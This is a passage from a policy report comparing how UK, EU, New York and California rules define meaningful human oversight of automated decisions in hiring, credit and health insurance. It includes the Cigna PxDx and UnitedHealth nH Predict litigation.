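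Under the Pentagon's directive, by contrast, judgment that a commander exercises before launch counts. A bank that argued that its managers had thought carefully about the lending criteria would fail the ICO's test, because that test requires human involvement in each decision.

The ICO's impact assessment for the draft guidance (ICO, 2026) found evidence that organisations were applying meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, lawyers expected final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice. Ministers can also clarify the test by regulation, which allows them to overrule the ICO's interpretation.

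### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with a statement that organisations may make one only in the three situations the GDPR already lists. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The legal difference may be small, because the word "only" would still rule out such decisions in any other situation.

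The change to the contract exception matters more. At present, an applicant can argue that an automated refusal was not "necessary" for a contract because an employee could have made the decision. The Commission's text would remove that argument by allowing automation even where an employee could have decided. Some businesses welcomed this as a clarification. It would let far more lenders and online platforms automate decisions without asking for consent, though they would still have to provide human intervention on request.

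| | GDPR now | Commission's proposal | UK since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for "solely" | Undefined; regulators ask for meaningful review | Unchanged | No "meaningful human involvement" |
| When software may decide alone | Contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent | The same three, with a wider contract exception | Generally, with strict limits for sensitive data |
| Human intervention afterwards | On request under a contract or consent; otherwise under the authorising law | Unchanged | On request |

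Member states were less keen to change Article 22. In February 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents their governments, circulated a compromise that appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council revised its text again in May and agreed its negotiating position in October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers that position on the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies but doesn't mention Article 22. Negotiations between the institutions could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own position, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and privacy.

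Another part of the package could make it harder to prove that a review was a sham. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests for personal data if the person abuses the right of access for purposes other than data protection. According to a European Trade Union Institute study described in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), the Omnibus would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber's drivers used access requests to defend their rights at work. If the Commission's wording became law, a company could dispute a driver's motive for making a similar request, and the driver might have to win that argument before seeing any record of the review.

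## The EU AI Act's duty of effective human oversight

The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone, whereas the EU AI Act regulates the software's design, even if a person makes the final decision. If an employer buys a program that ranks job applicants, the company that built it must design it so that people can oversee it, and the employer must assign people to do so. Neither duty applies yet, and a European committee is still writing the technical standard on human oversight.

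### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example. The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must make effective oversight possible.

Human oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A reviewer who could never catch a discriminatory rejection would clearly fall short, since they would not reduce any risk. But a reviewer who catches one in a hundred reduces the risk slightly, and Article 14 doesn't specify how much reduction is enough. It requires only that oversight measures be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

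The provider can build these measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the customer to take, or do both. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants might add a screen that explains each score, or tell employers to have a recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications.

Article 14 lists five abilities for overseers. Two are powers, to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system, and an inspector can test these by trying them. The other three depend largely on what the overseer knows and thinks: to "properly understand" the system's relevant capacities and limits, to interpret its output correctly, and to "remain aware" of automation bias, though an overseer who is aware of this bias can still give in to it.

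"As appropriate and proportionate" makes sense for a stop button, which matters much more on a surgical robot than on a program that sorts CVs overnight. But the provider of a cheap ranking program could argue that explaining every score would be disproportionate. The provider first decides what is proportionate, and an authority may never review that decision.

Article 14 is most precise about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. It requires two people to confirm each match separately. If each wrongly confirms one false match in five and they work independently, both will confirm only one in 25. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the rate stays at one in five. Article 12 also requires these systems to log who verified each match, so an inspector can at least check that two people are named.

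The two-person requirement does not apply to police, migration, border control or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A stadium operator would therefore need two people to check a match, while a police force might need only one, even though a false match could lead to an arrest.

### The employer's part

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months, as the European Commission's *Article 26* explains. Employers that use a high-risk system must tell affected workers and their representatives.

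Because the law divides the work this way, a provider can build a system that people are able to oversee, and an employer can then use it with little oversight. Suppose a ranking program explains its scores clearly and has a button for reversing them. An employer assigns one well-trained recruiter to check 1,500 rankings in an eight-hour day, or about 19 seconds each. The provider has probably met its duty. The employer has assigned a competent person with the authority to reverse a ranking, and can point out that Article 26 preserves a deployer's freedom to organise its own resources.

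A regulator could reasonably reply that "necessary support" includes enough time, but nobody has tested this reading. If the recruiter's review is too superficial to count as human involvement, the employer may also breach Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies.

The provider's instructions could close part of the gap. If the provider instructed employers to have a recruiter read at least 10% of rejected applications in full, an employer that skipped this would breach Article 26, and an inspector could check the logs. But a provider has little commercial reason to write such an instruction, since customers often buy ranking software to save recruiters' time.

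### How the wording changed

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Council of the EU agreed its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023. All three versions required effective oversight, but they differed on how much overseers should understand and what the system's user had to do.

| Text | What overseers must be able to understand | Duty to provide competent overseers |
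|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | "Fully understand" capacities and limitations | None on the organisation using the system |
| Council, 2022 | "Understand" them | Assign people with competence, training and authority |
| Parliament, 2023 | "Sufficiently understand" the relevant ones | Ensure overseers are competent, qualified, trained and have the necessary resources |
| Final act, 2024 | "Properly understand" the relevant ones | Assign people with competence, training, authority and support |

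The change from "fully" to "properly" made the duty easier to meet and more realistic, since even the developers of a large AI model don't fully understand it. The Commission's draft required these abilities "as appropriate to the circumstances", and the later texts added "proportionate". The Council introduced the exception to the two-person check for police and border authorities. These changes seem to result from bargaining, but the Commission, the Council and the Parliament all stopped short of proposing a minimum review time or a share of errors that an overseer must catch.

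There is better evidence that the openness was intentional. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission traced the practice of leaving technical details to standards back to 1985. Article 14 follows this practice, so avoiding an argument about AI wasn't the only reason for its vagueness. When legislators amended the act in 2026, they could also have made Articles 14 and 26 more precise, but they left them unchanged.

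### Who writes the detail

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. That month they published a quality management standard, the first of the harmonised standards to appear. The others were still in development.

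One of these is a draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, which provides terminology, requirements and guidance. The German standards body, DIN, published the draft on 7 August and opened it to public comment until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). DIN sells copies from €105.20.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on some AI standards if the consultation goes well, and to deal with comments in the next version. If this applies to the human-oversight draft, the first version could be published unchanged, even though a trade union objected in October that the draft sets no limit on reviewers' workloads. Companies could then design their products around that version for years.

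Nobody outside the committee can easily find out who is writing the standard. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics on who employs the experts, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each one. The Commission pointed to a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But an independent consultant may have technology companies as clients. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the inquiry, had asked for consultants to disclose their clients. It also claimed that a few large companies dominated the work.

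The Commission considered it reasonable for industry to have a "central" role, because the work requires technical expertise and companies are the main users of standards. It also listed participants with other interests, including the European Trade Union Confederation, which leads a task force on inclusiveness, and the European consumer association ANEC, which has experts in every working group. But ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year from the EU for its work on all kinds of standards, and the trade union confederation gets €366,000. A large technology company could spend more than that on AI standards alone.

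In November 2026 the European Ombudsman closed the case without finding maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*). Two days later, the Ombudsman announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she had nonetheless asked the Commission to be more open about the process.

Even a balanced standards committee could not fully specify what effective human oversight requires, because the Commission's request covers Article 14 but not Article 26. The Commission's checklist for assessing standards also requires them to address a product's design and properties, not an operator's competence or resources. The human-oversight standard could therefore require a screen that shows why an applicant got a low score, but it probably couldn't specify how many applications an employer should give each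 recruiter.

The Commission's guidelines could fill that gap. The 2026 amendments added Article 26 to the provisions the guidelines must cover, but set no deadline for the guidance on that article. National authorities will have to take the guidelines into account when they impose penalties. The Commission can also write "common specifications" to replace missing or inadequate standards. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory.

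### The new deadlines

The EU postponed the duties because the standards were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also cites delays in setting up national authorities. This part of the Omnibus is already law, unlike the proposed changes to the GDPR.

The duties for systems used in fields such as hiring, credit and education were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved by a year to 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and by these dates at the latest. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. If the human-oversight standard is late again, providers will have to work out what "effectively" means without it.

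Many systems may be exempt from the duties for much longer. If a provider puts a ranking program on the market before 2 December 2027, the act's high-risk duties will apply only if the design later changes significantly. The provider can keep selling the same model to new customers, so an employer that bought the program in 2029 might have no duty under Article 26 to assign anyone to oversee it. Providers update software often, so the exemption may not last, but they will have a reason to describe each update as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

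The Omnibus also weakened a related duty. Employers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to help staff develop it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent.

Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were more cosmetic than real and mainly bought time. Raposo considers the act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, but people who want stricter oversight could make the same complaint about the changes. The delay is useful only if somebody clarifies the duty before it takes effect. The standards organisations missed two deadlines, which delayed the start of the law. This could mean that lawmakers wanted to reassure the public, or that a standards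 committee found its task harder than anyone had expected.

### Penalties and authorities

Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its duties on high-risk systems, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower, and the Omnibus extended this lower limit to somewhat larger firms.

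National market surveillance authorities will enforce most of these duties. The Commission's AI Office will have exclusive responsibility for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Office can enter business premises, copy records and question staff, but it supervises a system's users only if they belong to the same group of companies as the provider. If a large AI company sold a recruitment tool built on its own model, the AI Office would investigate whether people could oversee the tool, and a national authority would investigate whether an employer had assigned anyone competent to oversee it.

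No authority has brought a case under Article 14 or 26, because neither applies yet. Once they do, a rejected applicant can complain to an authority, but the act itself creates no right to compensation.

### Auditing a recruitment program

An auditor could assess a ranking program with a checklist or by testing the people who use it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares the two methods. Its sample checklist covers whether overseers have learned about their tendency to trust AI too much, whether they have had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. In the test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice and correct bad outputs.

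| Ability in Article 14 | A checklist could show | A test with recruiters could show |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | Recruiters attended training and received error rates | Whether they recognise the kinds of CV the program ranks badly |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The training included a warning | How often they accept rankings that testers know are wrong |
| Interpret the output | The screen explains each score | Whether they mistake a score of 80 for an 80% chance of success |
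| Reverse a ranking | The button works | Whether they reverse the right rankings |
| Stop the system | The program halts safely | Whether they notice when it needs stopping |

The checklist is cheap and catches obvious failures, such as a program that doesn't let recruiters change a ranking. But an employer could pass every item even if its recruiters never opened a rejected application. Adding items would help only up to a point, because an auditor could add questions about skills, working hours and job design indefinitely.

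A test with users comes closer to measuring effectiveness, but someone still has to interpret the results. Suppose testers give recruiters 200 applications, each with a recommendation from the program, and 20 of the recommendations are wrong. The recruiters correct 12 of these but also reverse 9 of the 180 correct ones. Their review reduces the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 17, so the oversight helped a little.

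Now suppose the same recruiters review 2,000 real applications, and the program is wrong about only 1% of them. If the recruiters perform as they did in the test, they will correct 12 of the 20 errors but wrongly reverse 5% of the 1,980 sound recommendations, which is 99. Wrong decisions rise from 20 to 107. If every wrong decision matters equally, the recruiters' oversight now does more harm than good, even though they are as skilled as before. The employer might still prefer to keep the review if the 12 corrected errors were discriminatory rejections and the 99 new ones were close calls between similar applicants. Article 14 does not specify how an auditor should compare these errors.

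The testers also need to know which recommendations are wrong. A misread date is easy to identify, but it is harder to tell whether the program treated two groups fairly, because there are several definitions of fairness and a program can't satisfy all of them at once. Recruiters may also be more careful during a test than at the end of a normal day. The employer might have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff, and a small firm may not be able to afford even one.

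The paper suggests combining the methods, for instance by testing users when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would produce better evidence but would not set a pass mark. A committee could choose one, such as catching 80% of planted errors, but it would have to justify that figure both for systems that rank warehouse workers and for systems that score exams. The paper warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could afterwards justify whatever it did as the best option available.

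### Self-assessment and the case for standards

Under Article 43, the company that makes a recruitment program will normally do the official assessment itself, checking its own documentation and quality system and then declaring that the product complies. Among systems classed as high-risk because of their field of use, only biometric ones may need outside assessment. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the 2021 draft's reliance on self-assessment. A provider that chooses its own questions about oversight will tend to choose ones it can answer well, and its customers may treat the declaration as proof that the product is safe.

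Manheim and Homewood argue that the act assumes human oversight works, without giving evidence or clearly defining the requirement, and so leaves it to standards bodies to make oversight effective. They cite the legal scholar Riikka Koulu's warning that a human in the loop may become an "empty procedural shell".

Outside assessment would reduce the conflict of interest, but an independent auditor would also have no defined threshold for compliance. Manufacturers already assess many ordinary products themselves, and authorities can inspect those products later. This works reasonably well when a defect is visible or causes an accident that someone reports. But an applicant whom a program wrongly rejects usually gets the same email as other rejected applicants and can't tell that there was an error, so authorities would have to look for failures without waiting for complaints.

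The argument for leaving detail to standards is that the committee has technical expertise and can revise a standard without amending the law. The Commission also checks the committee's work. In February 2025 it reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems, including with how detailed their technical requirements were. It also rejected an existing international standard on AI management as a way to meet the act's quality-management duty, partly because that standard used a different concept of "risk". If the Commission approves a standard that falls short, member states and the Parliament can formally object.

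According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the human-oversight draft is not specific to any sector. A single document will have to cover software that ranks job applicants, scores exams and assesses borrowers, although overseers need different skills and amounts of time for each. This makes it harder for the draft to adapt a general duty to particular products, which supporters cite as another advantage of standards. The draft may leave each provider to decide what is appropriate for its own product, as Article 14 already does.

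## Two agencies define human involvement: New York and California

The EU AI Act's duties on hiring software will apply even if a recruiter makes the final decision. New York City and California impose duties on such software only if people play a small enough part in the decision, so an agency in each place had to define how small. New York City's agency based its definition on how much weight an employer gives the software, and California's on what a human reviewer knows, examines and has the power to change.

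### "Substantially assist or replace"

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and is used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias by race and sex every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use it. The law does not ban the software or require anyone to review its output.

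The auditor compares how often members of different groups advance. In an example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), about 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants advance, which gives Black applicants an "impact ratio" of 0.84. The rule sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although it might face a discrimination claim under other laws.

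The department first proposed a definition of "substantially assist or replace" in September 2022, in its *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules*. The law would apply only if an employer relied on the software's output alone, gave it more weight than any other criterion, or used it to "overrule or modify" conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

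ADP, a large payroll and personnel company, welcomed this because it left "supplemental uses" of machine learning outside the law. In comments on the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), the New York Civil Liberties Union pointed out that an employer could use two programs, weight them equally and escape the law for both. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued in *CDT Comments on NYC AEDT proposed rules* (2022) that "substantial" ordinarily includes anything important, and that employers would not have to disclose how they weighted the software's output.

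In December 2022 the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection removed the words "or modify" from its definition, explaining only that it wanted the definition to be "focused". If a recruiter puts a candidate on the interview list, then moves them to a reserve list because of a low score, the score has modified the recruiter's conclusion but arguably has not overruled it.

The second proposal drew 175 pages of written comments, according to JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules* (2023). The Center for Democracy & Technology warned in *CDT Comments on NYC's Revised AEDT Rules* (2023) that the change created "a loophole that could swallow the law", because employers could label outputs as recommendations and have people rubber-stamp them. In *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), the US Chamber of Commerce asked the department to narrow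 the definition further by keeping only the test of relying solely on the output and exempting automated résumé searches.

The final rule of April 2023 kept the December wording on human decisions but extended the law to more kinds of software by dropping a condition about how developers refine their models. It also added an example in which software needs an audit even though the employer uses it only for early screening of applicants.

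Job applicants had little part in this argument. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told the department in 2022 that software vendors, employers and firms hoping to sell audits had dominated the discussion.

### How an employer exempts itself

BABL AI, one of those audit firms, described how the exemption would work in practice. The firm would gain business from a broader law, but it also knows the products. Interview software typically shows a recruiter a computed personality score alongside the candidate's profile and other results, on the same screen or a click away. The employer can then say that the score was neither the only factor nor the main one, and that it did not overrule anyone. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* similarly said that most hiring software on the market sorts and scores applicants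 before people make the final decision.

"Weighted more" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a criterion's share in a formula or to its influence on the result. Suppose an employer averages a score from the software and a score from a phone interviewer. The formula weights them equally, so the employer can claim an exemption. But if the software's scores range from 0 to 100 and the interviewer's from 70 to 80, the software's score can change a candidate's average by 50 points and the interviewer's by only 5, so the software's scores will determine most comparisons between candidates.

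An employer that considers itself exempt does not have to tell anyone, which made the law's early record hard to interpret. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (4.6%) and 13 notices to candidates (3.3%). The others may have used no such software, used it and judged themselves exempt, or broken the law. The study concluded that a missing report does not show non-compliance, because employers have so much discretion over whether the law applies to them.

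The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. An auditor who finds hiring software and no published audit must still establish how much weight the employer gave the software before concluding that the employer broke the law. The department had particular trouble identifying violations by employers that did not disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted.

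The penalties could be substantial if the department detected more violations. The maximum is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts separately, so using the software for 200 days without an audit could cost almost $300,000. The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. As far as is publicly known, it had not fined anyone under the law by early December 2026. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such software affects employees.

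### California's three conditions

The California Privacy Protection Agency started with a broader definition than New York's. Its *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitate[s]" it. Software met the last test if its output was a key factor in a person's decision. The draft would therefore have covered software if a manager refused an application mainly because of its low score, even if the manager had read the file carefully. Even a spreadsheet could qualify, according to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, a summary of the version that the agency's board advanced in November 2024.

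Businesses objected that the draft was too broad, and in April 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the California Privacy Protection Agency about the draft's likely costs. The agency dropped "substantially facilitate" from the definition the following month. The change gave businesses much of what they wanted, but the agency also had a practical reason to make it, since the old definition might have covered a manager's spreadsheet. Several commenters still considered the new definition too broad. In its published replies, the agency disagreed and also rejected the opposite concern, that removing the term "artificial intelligence" would let companies claim that their AI was exempt.

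The final regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
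- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Britain's privacy regulator has proposed a similar test. Under California's version, review by a clerk who clicks "confirm" without opening a file does not count as human involvement, and neither does review by an expert who reads every file but cannot change the outcome. The test sets no minimum time for review, and it is unclear what "analyse" requires or how much information is "relevant". An employer might say that a one-page summary contains everything a reviewer needs, even if the software being reviewed wrote it.

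The board approved the regulations unanimously on 24 July 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (2025). They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions, so the agency cannot yet have punished anyone for a sham review under this definition. From 2027, businesses must notify people before using the technology for significant decisions, including hiring, and in many cases let them opt out or appeal to a person. Lawyers are already explaining how to avoid these duties. The National Law Review calls the three conditions the "human involvement" exception and advises companies to train their reviewers and have them actively examine the output.

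### The recruiter and the top ten

Suppose 300 people apply for a job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter interviews only the top ten. The recruiter understands the ranking, may interview any applicant, and studies the ten files closely before choosing whom to hire.

In New York, the ranking counts as an output and the choice of interviewees as an employment decision, since the law covers early screening. If the recruiter excluded the other 290 applicants based only on the ranking, the employer relied on the software alone and needs an audit. The employer might reply that the recruiter also considered the job's requirements and could have opened any file. To refute this, the department would need to know what the recruiter was thinking or have a record of which files they opened.

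California's definition should lead to the same result. The recruiter had the knowledge and authority to make a different choice but examined no other information about the 290 rejected applicants. The careful work on the ten finalists doesn't change this, because the other applicants had already been rejected when it began.

Small changes in what the recruiter does can separate the two definitions.

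| What the recruiter does | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews the top ten and opens no other file | Covered | Covered |
| Lets a formula combine the ranking equally with years of experience, then interviews the top ten without opening other files | Probably exempt | Covered |
| Studies all 300 files but gives the ranking the most weight | Covered | Exempt |
| Opens each file for five seconds, then interviews the top ten | Depends on how much weight the ranking had | Depends on whether five seconds allows any analysis |

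### What each agency gained and lost

New York's definition can cover software that strongly influences a competent reviewer. This is valuable because a trained recruiter with full authority may still follow a biased ranking, and an audit might reveal the bias. But the department made coverage depend on how heavily an employer relies on the software, which outsiders can rarely observe. An employer can also avoid the law by changing the weights in a formula or describing its decisions as "holistic", neither of which necessarily helps applicants.

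California's conditions are easier to check. An inspector can ask for training records, look at who has permission to change a ranking, and count the files each recruiter opened. An employer that wants to avoid the regulations also has to give applicants a reviewer who is able to help them. The employer might comply only symbolically, with a short training video and a log of files that nobody really read, but an inspector could still question the log.

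Genuine review can be affordable. In a comment on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, told the city's department that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year. Reading them all at two minutes each would take about 12,300 hours, roughly a year's work for seven full-time recruiters. Two minutes may be too little for a senior doctor's application, but it is much more time than most of the 290 rejected applicants in the example received.

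The drawback of California's choice is that software can influence many decisions without triggering any of these duties, provided that a qualified person reviews each one. The earlier draft would have covered many of those decisions. The exemption is also based on the assumption that human review protects applicants. One commenter in New York, who gave only the name Tim, objected that recruiters often scan a CV for ten seconds, decide on instinct and leave no record of their reasons. A recruiter like that might make a fair ranking less fair, and California's regulations would not require the employer to check for this.

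Neither definition requires an employer that claims an exemption to explain it publicly. If New York had required every employer that uses hiring software to name the software and explain any exemption it claimed, the students would have found disclosures on many more of the 391 employers' websites, and the department would have had a list of claims to check.

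## Health insurance denials that a clinician must decide

The test in California's privacy regulations is whether a reviewer understood the software and could overrule it. Health insurance laws usually start with the reviewer's profession, allowing only a doctor or another licensed clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Many states had such laws long before insurers talked about AI. These laws left room for software to pick the claims to refuse and a licensed doctor to sign the refusals.

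### 1.2 seconds a claim

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with the Capitol Forum, described PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna whose name is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna kept a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. If a claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for refusal. Company doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit fifty denials.

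At that average, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending a minute on each would have taken 5,000 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which comes to about 40 hours of work.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but it declined to give details. It also pointed out that these reviews took place after treatment, so patients had received the care and the dispute was over who paid. In court it called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx was an "algorithm". That denial could help an insurer under a law that regulates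 only AI, since a list of approved pairings is very different from machine learning. It helps much less under a law that reserves the decision to a clinician, because such a law excludes every other decision-maker, whatever it is called.

The savings came partly from skipping the review. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had simply paid many small claims. In 2014 it estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a proper review cost $200, reviewing all of them would cost $3.56 million, and paying the claims would be cheaper. A duty of real review can therefore help patients even if reviewers uphold every denial, because it makes denying small claims unprofitable. It would also let through some tests that patients don't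 need. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the team behind the system, said the system was designed to catch such tests.

Some people at Cigna had wondered whether the system was legal. A former official who helped conceive it recalled thinking it might fall into a "gray zone", and said the company's lawyers approved it. In practice, those lawyers were the first to interpret how the states' review laws applied to PxDx. Cigna used the system for more than a decade before the article appeared.

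### A director who "pushes the button"

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They relied on their health plans, which promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity, and on a state statute that predates SB 1120. The statute says that only a licensed physician or a competent licensed professional "may deny or modify" a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had complied with both because the patients themselves alleged that its doctors denied claims, using PxDx.

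Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He held this even assuming that Cigna deserved the most deferential treatment in interpreting its own plans. On the statute, he relied on the time spent on each request. He wrote that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds per request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

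At this stage of a case, a judge takes the patients' allegations as true, so Cigna can still show that the figure is wrong or misleading. The figure is also easier to judge than, say, forty seconds per file would be. In that time a doctor would have looked at some of the file, and neither the plan nor the older statute settles whether that is enough.

Drozd dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits. He also found that three of them lacked standing to challenge PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had declared that every PxDx denial comes with a particular letter, and these three had not received one. The patients suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of the system but had no evidence.

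By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed 29 October as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

### nH Predict and the appeals

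The suit against UnitedHealth, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, involves a subtler kind of pressure on reviewers. It concerns Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's own insurance for older and disabled people. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, built a tool called nH Predict that uses data on similar past patients to estimate how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the insurance industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of Lokken's rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

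The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors and made employees follow it under threat of dismissal. Potter cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of their predicted length. That would leave less than five hours' leeway on a 20-day stay if managers applied it to each patient, but more room for exceptions if they applied it to an average. UnitedHealth denies the allegations, and its Optum division has said that the tool does not make coverage determinations, according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. If the plaintiffs are right, a log of time spent per file might not reveal the problem, because a clinician can read a file for twenty minutes and still be afraid to disagree with the forecast.

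The "90% error rate" that news reports often give for nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time. The figure covers only appealed denials. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) says that some of the complaint's data on denials seems to cover the whole Medicare Advantage market, not just the company's own plans.

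Across the Medicare Advantage market, appeals alone establish little about how often denials are wrong. In 2023, according to Potter, insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials, or 384,000, and won more than 80% of the appeals, or about 307,000. Insurers were therefore wrong in about 10% of all denials if every unappealed denial was correct, and in about 98% if every unappealed denial was wrong. The true share is probably well inside that range, since patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, but many sick people with strong cases give up.

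The complaint's other well-known figure, that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, is far below 12%. It matches 2021 federal data that Rogin reported for PBS, but those data came from plans sold on the public insurance marketplace, a different kind of coverage. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers was more careful in her letter to Cigna about PxDx. ProPublica reported that she noted appeals overturned about 80% of Cigna's denials in another line of business, and asked what would follow "if these figures are at all illustrative" of its commercial plans.

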